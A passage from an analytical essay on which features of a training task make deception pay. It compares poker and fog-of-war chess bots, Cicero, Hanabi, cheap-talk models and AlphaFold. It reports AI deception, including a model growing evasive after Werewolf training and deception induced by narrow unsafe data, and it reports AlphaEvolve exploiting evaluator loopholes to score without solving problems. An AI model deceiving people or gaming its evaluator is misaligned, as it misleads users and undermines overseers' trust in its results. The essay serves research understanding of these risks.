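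The shift resembles what happened on the hidden side of the games, where unverifiable accusations became more common than checkable falsehoods. Carry-over from the games is therefore a reasonable explanation, but the evidence comes from one small model, and one other model both played the human and judged the answers. The trained model also sometimes took no action. Researchers could test whether practice at deceiving caused the evasiveness by training one copy only on the majority side and another only on the hidden side, then comparing their answers.

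Indirect evidence suggests that narrow training can have much broader effects. As El and Zou describe it, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on narrow sets of unsafe examples began to behave harmfully or deceptively in unrelated areas. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that a model became dishonest when such examples made up just 1% of the data in an ordinary training task. By contrast, outright lying by He's model fell in the assistant conversations, possibly because a false accusation is a legitimate move in Werewolf, and learning to make one need not teach a model that it is a harmful system.

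*Multi-agent KTO* similarly holds that bluffing within a game is fundamentally different from real-world deception and should stay confined to games. He and colleagues did not test whether how a game is presented matters. They could have trained one copy of the model with prompts stressing that it is playing a game in which everyone expects lies, and another on the same rules presented as real work. If the first copy were less evasive than the second when used as an assistant, that would support the idea that presenting the training as a game helps confine what the model learns to the game.

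Honesty can also carry over in the opposite direction, from other settings into games. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which released models deceived other players 73% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 6% to 100%. The researchers then applied two existing methods for making models honest about themselves. The first adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, and the second trains the model. Both reduced deception in the game, and the first worked better when applied more strongly. Deceiving other players and being dishonest about oneself therefore seem to depend partly on the same features of a model. Deception learned in games would also need such shared features to carry over to other settings.

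## How AlphaFold is trained, and why misleading anyone gains it nothing

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, differs from every system described so far because no other player, client or customer makes decisions that affect its results. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold uses the order of the amino acids in the chain to predict this shape in minutes or hours. Measuring one shape in the laboratory can take months or years.

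### From a sequence to a structure

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2. Its main inputs are a protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins, often from other species. The related sequences carry information about shape because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. If biologists have already measured the structure of a close relative, AlphaFold can use that too. Accuracy falls sharply when AlphaFold has fewer than about 30 related sequences.

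The first part of the network uses these sequences to work out how each pair of residues (the amino acids in the chain) is related in space. The second part starts with all the residues at the same point and repeatedly moves and turns them until they form a structure. AlphaFold then feeds the result back in and repeats the process several times. The final output is the coordinates of every atom except the hydrogens.

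DeepMind trained the network by supervised learning on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures measured in laboratories. Training took about 11 days.

In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. According to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, nearly two-thirds of the predictions were comparable in quality to laboratory structures.

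### Frame aligned point error

Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss. The main part of AlphaFold 2's loss is the frame aligned point error (FAPE). In *AlphaFold*, a set of university course notes, Ahn and Kim (2026) explain it roughly as follows.

1. Give each residue a local frame, meaning a position and an orientation from which to measure.
2. From each residue's frame, record where every atom lies in the predicted structure, and do the same in the measured structure.
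3. Calculate the distance between each atom's predicted and measured positions, and count any distance above 10 ångströms as 10.
4. Average these distances over all frames and atoms.

In symbols, for N frames and M atoms,

FAPE = 1/(N × M) × sum over i and j of min(10, |x_ij − y_ij|),

where x_ij is the predicted position of atom j from residue i's frame, and y_ij is its measured position from the same residue's frame.

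For a small example, take three residues in a straight line, 4 ångströms apart and facing the same way, with one atom each. Suppose the prediction gets the first two right but puts the third 3 ångströms too far to one side. The errors are then:

| Measured from | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Atom 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residue 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Residue 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Residue 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The last row differs because residue 3's frame moved with its atom, so the other two atoms appear out of place. The loss is 12/9, or about 1.3 ångströms. If the third residue were 30 ångströms off, the cap would limit the loss to 40/9, or about 4.4, instead of 13.3. This keeps one badly misplaced region from dominating training. *Flow Autoencoders are Effective Protein Tokenizers* (2025) reports that training is unstable without the cap.

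FAPE also penalizes a residue that is in the right place but faces the wrong way. If residue 2 were turned sideways by 90 degrees, atoms 1 and 3 would each be about 5.7 ångströms out of place when measured from its frame, giving a loss of about 1.3. Moving or rotating the whole protein doesn't change the loss, because every measurement is relative to some residue. A mirror image should raise the loss, and does, because biological molecules are left- or right-handed.

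### What the rest of the loss measures

The blog post *overfit8 alphafold2 the structure network* (2024) gives the full loss as

0.5 × FAPE + 0.5 × auxiliary + 0.3 × distances + 2.0 × sequences + 0.01 × confidence.

| Term | What the network produces | What training compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| FAPE | Final atom positions | Measured positions |
| Auxiliary | Intermediate positions and side-chain angles | Measured positions and angles |
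| Distances | Probabilities for the distance between each pair of residues | Measured distances |
| Sequences | Guesses at amino acids hidden from the network | The hidden amino acids |
| Confidence | An estimate of how accurate each residue's position is | The accuracy it achieved |

In a final stage of training, DeepMind added a penalty for physically impossible structures.

None of these loss terms depends on what a reader believes or does, so a prediction has the same loss whether a biologist trusts it, doubts it or never sees it. Training a poker program on its winnings, by contrast, rewards it for influencing what the opponent believes about the cards, because a bluff wins only if the opponent folds. The training doesn't score how truthfully a bet reflects the hand.

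If poker training treated each bet as a forecast that the bettor held the winning hand, and penalized wrong forecasts, bluffing would disappear. The best policy would be Ferguson and Ferguson's "honest strategy" of betting only winning hands, even though it earns less.

A protein also folds the same way whatever AlphaFold predicts, whereas Cicero's messages could change what England did. Laboratories had measured the training structures before the network made its first prediction.

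Biologists use AlphaFold's predictions to help interpret blurry experimental data, so some newer entries in the Protein Data Bank may reflect its mistakes. The structures used to train AlphaFold 2 were all public by April 2018, too early to be affected. A later model could learn these errors, but its training would still not reward a prediction for its effect on future entries.

### A confidence score that training checks

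AlphaFold also estimates how accurate its prediction is at each residue. The score, called pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 and predicts how well the distances between nearby residues will match those in the measured structure. A biologist may use this score to decide whether to spend months on an experiment, so an inflated score could do real harm.

Overstating confidence raises the loss, however. AlphaFold divides the accuracy scale into bands and assigns a probability to each, but two bands, "accurate" and "inaccurate", are enough to show why. Suppose the network places 60% of a certain kind of residue accurately and has no way to tell which ones. If it gives each a probability q of being accurate, the average penalty is

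−0.6 × log q − 0.4 × log(1 − q).

| Stated chance of being accurate | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.87 |
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 95% | 1.23 |

The confidence penalty is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true rate. Although this penalty has a weight of only 0.01 in the training loss, training doesn't reward exaggerated confidence, because no other term favors a higher confidence score.

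Jumper and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy on 10,795 protein chains that were newer than the training data. The best-fitting line was

accuracy = 0.997 × confidence − 1.17,

so a score of 90 corresponded to an average accuracy of about 88.6. The correlation was 0.76, which means that confidence accounted for about 58% of the variation in accuracy. The scores were therefore close to right on average, but could be far off for a particular protein.

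DeepMind favored high confidence in two places. It trained a first network, used it to predict about 350,000 structures that nobody had measured, and kept the more confident predictions as extra training data for the final network. AlphaFold also runs five trained models on each protein and picks the most confident result. Both steps could let overconfident mistakes through, but neither rewards a network for inflating its scores, because the selection happens after that network is trained.

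Other researchers have built searches in which high confidence does pay. *Precision Design of Cyclic Peptides using AlphaFold* (2025) describes a search for short, ring-shaped protein chains that would attach to a target on gp120, a surface protein of HIV. The search changes the sequence to reduce

(average squared distance from the target) / (average confidence)².

The search can therefore improve its result by finding sequences that raise AlphaFold's confidence, and a single change to a sequence often made the confidence jump. It may well settle on sequences for which AlphaFold is wrongly confident, and a chemist could waste time making them. But the search changes the sequence, not AlphaFold, and a high score improves the search's result whether or not a chemist believes the score.

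### Invented structure in AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 can produce convincing falsehoods even though it gains nothing from deceiving people. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes how the program extends prediction to DNA, RNA, and small molecules such as drugs. The program uses a generative method called diffusion. During training, the network receives measured atom positions with random noise added and learns to recover the originals. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step.

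The method produces sharp local detail even where the network is uncertain about the overall arrangement. This is a problem in disordered regions, the parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually drew these as long, loose ribbons that biologists could easily recognize. AlphaFold 3 sometimes folded them into compact, plausible structures that do not exist. *AlphaFold 3*, a review of the program, explains that the network can treat the disorder as noise and remove it, creating a false order that researchers may misread.

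The training data did little to prevent AlphaFold from inventing structure in disordered regions. Laboratories often can't determine the positions of disordered residues, so the archive leaves them out. One structure of the nuclear pore, a large assembly that controls traffic into the cell's nucleus, is missing 1,854 residues. The loss can't score a prediction without a measured position to compare it with, so training doesn't penalize the network for inventing structure there.

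Abramson and colleagues reduced the problem by adding structures predicted by an earlier program, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data. In these structures, disordered regions appear as extended loops, which AlphaFold 3 learned to imitate. Loose loops expose more surface to water, so the program also favors predictions with more exposed surface when it ranks several for the same protein. Any invented structure that remains usually has very low confidence scores.

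The confidence scores required a change to the training. Each diffusion training step removes noise only once, so it doesn't produce a finished structure whose accuracy the network could learn to predict. Abramson and colleagues had the network generate complete structures during training, compared them with measured ones, and used those comparisons to train the confidence score.

This fix took readers into account in one respect. Biologists recognize an extended loop as a sign of disorder, even though it is no more accurate a picture of a disordered region than a compact fold is. The developers therefore chose training data that would make the output less misleading, but the network still learned only to match the structures it was given.

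### A false output and a deceptive one

A program that regularly invents folds can regularly create false beliefs. Under the behavioral definition of Park and colleagues, this is deception only if the false beliefs help bring about what the training rewarded. Poker bluffs meet this condition, but AlphaFold 3's invented folds do not. Readers' beliefs don't affect the training loss, so the program would invent the same folds even if every reader already knew the true structure.

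Park and colleagues count it as deception when language models repeat popular misconceptions. Training often rewards a language model for doing this, since the misconceptions are common in its training text. The same label fits AlphaFold 3 less well. Its training rewarded resemblance to archived structures rather than truth about disordered regions, but it gave no reward for predicting a compact fold where the archive had no measurement.

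The stricter, intent-based definition requires a program to act on one belief while producing another. Jumper and colleagues produced relevant evidence when they studied how AlphaFold 2 works, though they weren't testing its honesty. For each of the 48 blocks in the first part of the network, they trained a separate module to turn the block's information into a protein structure. Four passes through the network gave 192 intermediate structures per protein. After the first few blocks, the structures improved steadily until the network could do no better. For a difficult protein from the COVID-19 virus, the network rearranged the structure many times before settling on one. These intermediate structures show no sign that the network found a better structure and withheld it, though a few examples can't rule that out for every protein.

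### Confident mistakes

People can misread even a well-trained score when they use it for a different purpose. Biologists often want to know whether AlphaFold has correctly predicted how two proteins fit together, and they rely on ipTM, a score that estimates the accuracy of the contact between them. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) fitted a rising curve to predictions of known quality to convert such scores into probabilities that a prediction would pass a standard quality threshold. A raw score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of a good prediction, and anyone who reads it that way may be overconfident, even though training did not reward the network for misleading them.

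Antibodies are particularly difficult. *FAFE* (2024) describes a version of AlphaFold 2 trained further on antibodies and the molecules they attach to. The researchers made 25 predictions for each case and used the confidence score to choose one. The chosen prediction was acceptable in 44% of cases, but at least one of the 25 was acceptable in 59%. So in 15% of cases, using the score meant choosing a bad prediction when an acceptable one was available. All the success rates in this comparison match whole numbers out of 32, so the test probably had 32 cases, and the gap is about five of them.

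Agreement among repeated predictions can be misleading too. Cereblon, a protein that several drugs target, is open when nothing is attached to it and closed when a drug is. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases, including in all ten predictions of the protein with nothing attached. Abramson and colleagues also found that 4.4% of predictions in one benchmark had a molecule with the wrong handedness, even though they penalized this when ranking results. In some predictions of large assemblies, whole chains overlapped, which is physically impossible.

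### AlphaFold and its successors in 2026

DeepMind no longer has a dedicated AlphaFold team. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that some members moved to other Google projects or to the drug company Isomorphic Labs, while John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic. The prediction server is still available, and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million predictions. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, told Randolph that the problem of predicting how proteins change shape and bind to other molecules is not yet fully solved.

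Newer programs have overtaken AlphaFold 3 on some of these problems. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a system that more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of how proteins and small molecules fit together. In May Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, an open program built on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places at CASP17 in Rome. Their program runs several prediction engines and selects the best candidate. One of its wins was for estimating the accuracy of predictions, so CASP now also tests confidence against measurements.

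Specialized programs still learn from the same kind of comparison. *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (2026) describes a model whose loss adds up errors in atom positions, contacts between residues and the protein's overall size. Like AlphaFold's loss, it has no term for how a reader responds to the prediction.

General-purpose language models have begun to predict structures too. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that coding agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but much worse without them. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang) argues that such models mostly remember biological data from their training. Zheng also found that the agents were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. AlphaFold's developers trained it specifically to estimate its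 own accuracy, and its loss doesn't reward pleasing a reader. We can't assume either is true of a research agent trained on people's judgments of its work.

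## Which features of a task make deception pay

Bluffing earned Pluribus chips, while a misleading prediction would earn AlphaFold nothing. Four features of a task seem to explain the difference:

1. Another decision-maker affects the score.
2. That decision-maker lacks something the agent knows, such as its cards or its plans.
3. Their interests conflict at least partly, so a mistake by one can benefit the other.
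4. The score depends on the outcome, and not on how accurately the agent's signals describe the facts.

Poker has all four features that make deception useful. The opponent chooses whether to fold, can't see the bettor's cards, and loses whatever the bettor wins. There is also no penalty for a misleading bet. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, has no other decision-maker to influence, and its training loss measures accuracy directly. Comparing it with poker can't show which feature matters, because the two differ in several ways. Games that lack only one of the four features are more informative.

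The table adds Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board, and Hanabi, a cooperative card game. A dash means the question doesn't apply.

| Task | Another decision-maker | It lacks information | Interests conflict | Score depends on outcome, not accuracy | Does deception pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | — | — | No | No |
| Chess and Go | Yes | No | Fully | Yes | Only against players who miscalculate |
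| Fog of War chess | Yes | Yes | Fully | Yes | Yes, through moves |
| Poker | Yes | Yes | Fully | Yes | Yes, through bets |
| Stratego | Yes | Yes | Fully | Yes | Yes, through moves |
| Hanabi | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Rarely, and then it helps the whole team |
| Diplomacy | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Sometimes, through moves and words |

### Chess with and without fog

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, so neither can misrepresent a position. Chess players still set traps, which are moves that invite a natural-looking but losing reply. A swindle is a trap that rescues a player from a lost position. The victim sees every piece but fails to work out what will happen next. A player who calculated perfectly would never fall for a trap, so traps are useful only against players with limited skill or time.

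Ordinary chess engines have little use for traps, because they judge each move by the opponent's best reply. But some versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero start with pieces missing, to give human opponents a chance. Against perfect play they would usually lose, so they depend on human mistakes. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, whose author is unsure of some details, reports that these versions trained against networks that imitate human players. Until recently, they played worse if they searched past about 1,000 simulated continuations, because the extra search found refutations of their best ideas, including some that a person might well have missed.

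A setting called contempt addresses this problem. As Sadler explains in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, the user can set Leela's opponent as, for example, 400 Elo points weaker, so Leela should score about 91% against them. Leela then looks for sharper moves, which give a weaker player more chances to make mistakes.

The handicapped versions of Leela do best when people have little time to think. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that Leela won 178 games, drew two and lost none when each player had one minute plus one second per move, against opponents with an average Lichess rating of 2560. The post puts Leela's strength above 3400 on the same scale at that speed, but at only about 2800 in games of five minutes or more. In *Leela odds challenges on Lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026), the Leela Chess Zero project offers a prize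 for beating the engine when it starts without both knights, and expects that only a top grandmaster could win it.

These results fit the idea that traps exploit limited calculation, although hurried players also blunder when no one has set a trap. The contempt setting is better evidence, because it changes the engine's moves to suit an opponent who will misread them. An engine that regularly chooses a move because people will wrongly think a pawn is safe to take arguably meets Park's behavioral definition of deception. The second condition therefore covers large gaps in skill as well as hidden cards, since both can leave one player unaware of something the other knows.

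In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king instead of by checkmate. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program for this game that beat the top-ranked human player by 16 games to 4.

Obscuro bluffs, as in one game against itself where White used an unprotected bishop to capture a piece on a defended square. Black could have taken the bishop with its queen, but it couldn't see where White's queen was. If White's queen had been guarding the bishop, Black would have lost its queen for a bishop. If Black had been able to see the whole board, it would have taken the bishop.

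An opening trap in the same game works much like a balanced poker bluff. White moves a pawn to c4 and Black replies with a pawn to d5. White can then bring its queen to a4, where it attacks the black king from a square Black can't see. White also threatens the pawn on d5, and Black has no move that meets both threats. If White always attacked the king, Black would block the attack, and if White never did, Black could concentrate on the pawn. Zhang and Sandholm calculate that White gains almost a pawn on average by making the queen move rarely and usually developing a knight. In one of Obscuro's games against itself, Black guessed wrong and lost its king after two moves.

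The comparison between the two kinds of chess isolates the effect of hiding the board unusually well. Obscuro judges positions with the evaluation function of Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine, which is designed for games where both players can see everything. That function gives Obscuro no reason to bluff, so the bluffs must come from its search, which uses a method related to counterfactual regret minimization to plan for the many positions that each player might think they are in. Zhang and Sandholm give examples of bluffs but no count, so the comparison shows that hiding the board makes bluffing worthwhile, but not how common bluffing becomes.

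### Hidden cards and a shared score

Hanabi has plenty of hidden information but no conflict between players, who all receive the same score. As Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Hanabi Challenge*, two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, each running from 1 to 5 in one color. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints from their teammates. A hint must be true and must point out all of a player's cards of one color or one rank. The team starts with eight hint tokens and can never give more than 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card it needs.

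A misleading signal usually loses points for the whole team, including the sender, so players try to put as much information as possible into each hint. If someone points out a single red card that can be played immediately, its owner will probably infer that it is playable, because there would be little other reason to mention it.

Skilled players do have one tactic that creates a false belief. Suppose Anna tells Clara that one of Clara's cards is a 2. Clara assumes it is the white 2, which the team needs next, but it is the red 2, which nobody can play until the red 1 is down. Ben, who plays between them, sees that Clara is about to make a mistake. He reasons that Anna would give such a hint only if he held the red 1, so he plays his newest card. It is the red 1, which makes Clara's red 2 playable, so Anna's single hint has helped the team play two cards.

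Players call this a finesse. It might count as deception under Park's behavioral definition, since it is a regular practice that uses a false belief to score points. But Clara's mistake lasts less than a round and helps her as much as anyone else. The finesse is useful only because hints are scarce. If Anna could speak freely, she would tell Ben to play his red 1. When players have exactly the same interests, misleading someone is useful only if it helps them too and speaking plainly is against the rules or would use too many resources.

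Shared interests don't guarantee completely accurate reports. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a program that learns to send reports to a rational decision-maker who wants the same outcome. Because the program occasionally sends a random message while learning, the decision-maker treats every report with some caution. The program can then do better by exaggerating to correct for that caution, which benefits both sides. In the paper's baseline case, any messages the program settled on would keep at least 98% of the possible benefit of full honesty.

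### When words are worth believing

The four conditions are enough to make bluffing with moves advantageous, but lying in words requires a fifth condition, that the listener has a reason to take the words seriously.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the listener has no reason to act on what the speaker says. If a message led the listener to a choice that was better for the speaker, that choice would be worse for the listener, who would do better to ignore the message. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Wolitzky, 2024), gives the formal result that in every equilibrium of such a game, both sides do as well as if the speaker's messages had carried no information. This is why Bakhtin and colleagues write that communication "has no value" in chess, Go and poker.

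In poker and Stratego, actions mislead because they could also be part of a real attack. A poker bet is harder to ignore than a remark because the opponent has to fold, call or raise, and players make the same bet with strong hands as when bluffing. A Stratego player who ignores an unknown piece chasing their 8 may lose the 8.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much information messages can carry when two sides' interests partly agree. In its model, one side knows a number and sends a message about it, and the other side then chooses an action. The message itself doesn't affect either side's payoff.

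Suppose England knows how serious a threat Russia poses, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. France decides how much help to send, on the same scale. France wants its help to match the threat, while England wants 0.1 more. Each side loses the square of the difference between the help France sends and the amount that side wanted.

England can't make exact reports that France will believe. If France took them literally, England would add 0.1 to each one, and France would soon learn to subtract it. But France can believe a vaguer report, in which England calls the threat "minor" if it is below 0.3 and "serious" if it is above. France then sends the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the threat is 0.3, England would like France to send 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. England does better with "minor" for lower threats and "serious" for higher ones,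 so it has no reason to misuse either word.

If England's bias is b, the boundaries between messages follow the rule

next boundary = 2 × this boundary − previous boundary + 4b.

Starting from 0 and ending at 1, this gives the finest set of messages that can last:

| How much extra help England wants | Ranges that England can report |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 |
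| 0.25 or more | None, so France ignores it |

The closer the two sides' interests are, the more England can tell France. England is vague at equilibrium, but it doesn't lie. When England calls a threat of 0.35 serious, France sends much more help than it would want to if it knew the exact level, but it correctly believes that the threat is above 0.3.

Lies work when the listener takes words more literally than the speaker uses them. That can easily happen in Diplomacy, where a player often can't tell whether a new ally is honest. It may also have happened in Ying's contract experiment, where each bidder wanted the contract whatever its true price and schedule were. Wolitzky notes that a speaker who always wants the same decision can't tell a rational listener anything useful, so a fully rational client would have given little weight to promises that every bidder had reason to make. But the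 simulated client was told to give bidders credit for such promises, which left room for false ones.

A buyer can sometimes believe a seller who only wants a sale. In an example from Wolitzky's notes, a seller has two products, and the buyer will purchase at most one. The seller doesn't care which, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. If the two products' values and the value of not buying are all spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling the buyer which product is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. The buyer would ignore a claim that both products are excellent.

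### What learning programs do with cheap talk

Equilibrium theory shows which messages can last, but a learning program might never find them. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two simple reinforcement learners play a version of the Crawford and Sobel game with six possible states. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of conflict between the players' interests. Most runs ended at or very near an equilibrium. The messages carried less information as the conflict grew, as theory predicts.

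Calvano and colleagues also studied the case in which the program is rewarded for a higher action than the one that is best for the decision-maker. In their model, only the program learned, while the decision-maker always knew the program's current policy and responded to it perfectly. This case has no stable outcome. In simulations, the program used a single message for all the high values and kept inflating its reports of the low ones, and the decision-maker kept discounting those reports. The messages still carried a lot of information, and both sides did better than in the best equilibrium.

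The constant inflation didn't fool this decision-maker, who always knew what the current messages meant, but people who deal with such a program usually won't know its policy. Someone who relied on last month's meanings would overestimate the values in the reports, and the program would benefit. This is my main reservation about using the model as reassurance about real advice systems.

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, tested the role of conflict more directly by changing only how far the players' interests diverged. A neural network saw a target on a circle and sent a message to a second network, which chose a point. The second network's target lay further around the circle, by anything from 0 degrees (full agreement) to 180 degrees (one side's gain is exactly the other's loss). If the messages carried no information, the chosen point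 would be 90 degrees from each network's target on average.

The networks' combined error rose steadily with the distance between their targets. By 120 degrees the messages carried almost no information, and at 180 degrees they carried none. A network had nothing to gain from misleading a partner with the same target, or from listening to one with the opposite target. Lies in words can therefore benefit the liar only between these extremes, where Diplomacy and most bargaining fall.

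Noukhovitch and colleagues also argue that a message can influence a listener without informing it, so researchers who measure only influence can mistake manipulation for communication. They use the same reasoning to reinterpret *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), in which self-interested agents failed to use a cheap-talk channel effectively. The agents may have learned to keep the channel useless, because communication develops only when both sides benefit from it.

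### Charging for inaccuracy

The example of England and France can also test the fourth condition. Suppose France later discovers the true threat, and the rules deduct 0.2 times the error in England's report from England's score. If France believes the reports, exaggerating by an amount d brings France's help closer to what England wants and gains England

0.1² − (0.1 − d)² = 0.2d − d².

The fine is 0.2d, which is always more than the gain. England now does best by reporting the exact threat, although France still makes the decision, lacks the information, and wants something different from England. Wolitzky's notes mention a similar "lying cost", which economists use to identify the most plausible equilibria.

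A fine that is too small does not remove the incentive to exaggerate. If the fine were 0.05 times the error, England would still gain by exaggerating a little. Fining errors also requires a way to establish the truth afterward, which AlphaFold's training has whenever a laboratory has measured the protein's structure.

### Forced and permitted deception

A task rewards deception if a player who never deceives wins less than it could. Poker is one example. In the toy betting game, the honest strategy earned half the pot on average, while the best strategy, which bluffs, earned three-quarters. Fog of War chess also rewards deception, because a player whose moves are fully predictable effectively shows its pieces to an opponent whose own pieces stay hidden. Zhang and Sandholm expect such a player to lose quickly to any competent opponent.

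But more unpredictability isn't always better. Obscuro chooses among at most three moves per turn, and plays a single move when it estimates that randomizing would be unsafe. It scored 70% against a version without these limits. A program with imperfect calculations gives some probability to bad moves, so it plays them more often when it randomizes more.

Diplomacy allows players to lie but does not require it. Cicero scored more than twice the human average in the league, and in later games it broke commitments in fewer than 1% of its messages to people. Frequent lying is evidently not necessary to beat good amateur players.

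Cicero's win doesn't show that honesty is the best strategy in Diplomacy, because it might have won by choosing moves well, and nobody has tested an equally skilled liar against people. Kramár's agents that broke contracts also beat honest agents by a wide margin until other players began to punish them. Diplomacy requires some secrecy too, because a player who announced every attack would let its opponents prepare. A player can keep its plans secret without saying anything false, although its silence may leave an ally with a mistaken belief.

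Games played by language models also differ in whether they require deception. Blood on the Clocktower forces the Demon to lie, while LieCraft lets players choose whether to take a role that requires lying. A developer who wants an honest poker program must accept lower winnings or change the program's reward. For a task like Diplomacy, the developer may be able to choose a fairly honest policy with little loss in performance. But training that rewards only winning favors keeping an occasional lie if it improves the chance of winning even slightly.

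### Whether harder optimization brings deception

The computing budgets of these systems don't support the alternative explanation that deception comes from optimization itself, so that any system trained hard enough will start to mislead people.

Pluribus learned to bluff with much less computation than it took to train AlphaFold 2. Brown and Sandholm computed Pluribus's basic strategy in 12,400 core hours. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of Google's specialized chips for about 11 days, or roughly 33,800 core hours for one network, and AlphaFold uses five. The actual difference is larger than the hours suggest, because each of those cores does far more arithmetic per hour than an ordinary processor core.

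The hardware that programs use during play shows no clear relationship either. Except for Obscuro's, the figures come from Brown and Sandholm.

| Program | Game | Hardware during play | Does bluffing pay in this game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs | No |
| Deep Blue (1997) | Chess | 480 custom chips | No |
| Libratus (2017) | Two-player poker | 100 CPUs | Yes |
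| Pluribus (2019) | Six-player poker | 2 CPUs | Yes |
| Obscuro (2025) | Fog of War chess | Consumer hardware | Yes |

The machines span nearly three decades, so their chip counts are only roughly comparable. Still, AlphaGo used far more computing power than Pluribus, even though Go, unlike poker, has no hidden information to bluff about.

More optimization can even reduce deceptive play. Leela's handicapped versions got worse at exploiting people when deeper search found the replies that refuted their own ideas. In the toy betting game, a program that chooses at random already bluffs with half its losing hands, which is the equilibrium rate. Training teaches it to bet all its winning hands, so a smaller share of its bets are bluffs. Deceptive play therefore seems to depend more on what a system gains from misleading others than on how hard developers optimize it.

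This argument rests on a handful of very different systems, and it leaves several possibilities open. Where deception already helps a system, more optimization may make it subtler or harder to catch. Obscuro would be a good program for testing this. Zhang and Sandholm found that a version given an eighth of a second to think scored 56% against one given a sixteenth, and that a version given 16 seconds still scored 52% against one given 8. They did not report whether the stronger versions bluffed more often or more successfully.

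More capable systems may also benefit from deception in tasks where weaker ones would not. A program that can predict how people respond to its messages can exploit opportunities that a simpler program would miss. As the skill gap between programs and people grows, people may also fail to see the consequences of facts in plain view, as Leela's opponents do. The stronger side can then have something to hide even in a task where equally skilled players would have no hidden information.

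## What the comparison with AlphaFold cannot settle

AlphaFold and Cicero differ in many ways besides whether deception helps them. AlphaFold used supervised learning on laboratory measurements, while Cicero combined imitation of people, self-play and planning. AlphaFold returns atom positions and confidence scores and then stops, while Cicero moves armies, answers its opponents and can write almost any English sentence. Any of these differences could explain why Cicero misled people in ways that AlphaFold did not, so the comparison can't show that the task is the cause.

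Systems that share only some of AlphaFold's features help narrow the explanation. For instance, a small range of outputs does not prevent deception, since Pluribus bluffed using only bets and DeepNash bluffed using only moves.

### Imitating liars

Supervised learning doesn't prevent deception either, if the examples contain lies. Cicero's language model learned only by imitation, and it falsely claimed to have a girlfriend. After imitation training, and before any reinforcement learning, the small model that He and colleagues trained on hidden-role games was already accusing players it knew to be innocent. *AI Deception* also cites a 2023 program that learned Werewolf from records of human games, but doesn't say how often it lied.

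AlphaFold's results therefore depend on its data as well as its method. It learned from measured structures, whereas many of the messages Cicero learned from were written by people trying to win.

### Reinforcement learning with a mechanical checker

DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning, as DeepNash did, but it writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that AlphaProof and a companion program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The two programs scored 28 points out of 42, which would have earned a silver medal, though they took much longer than the contest allows. Bluffing could not have raised that score, because Lean rejects an invalid step however convincing it looks.

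Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't make deception useful. But AlphaProof depends on Lean, a checker that is almost impossible to fool, and most checkers are weaker.

AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, sometimes scored well without solving the problem when its evaluator was weaker. In this system, a language model writes variations on a computer program, an evaluator runs and scores each one, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on 67 mathematical problems and reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes in the evaluator. One kind of loophole arose when the evaluator tested a condition only at selected points, although it had to hold everywhere.

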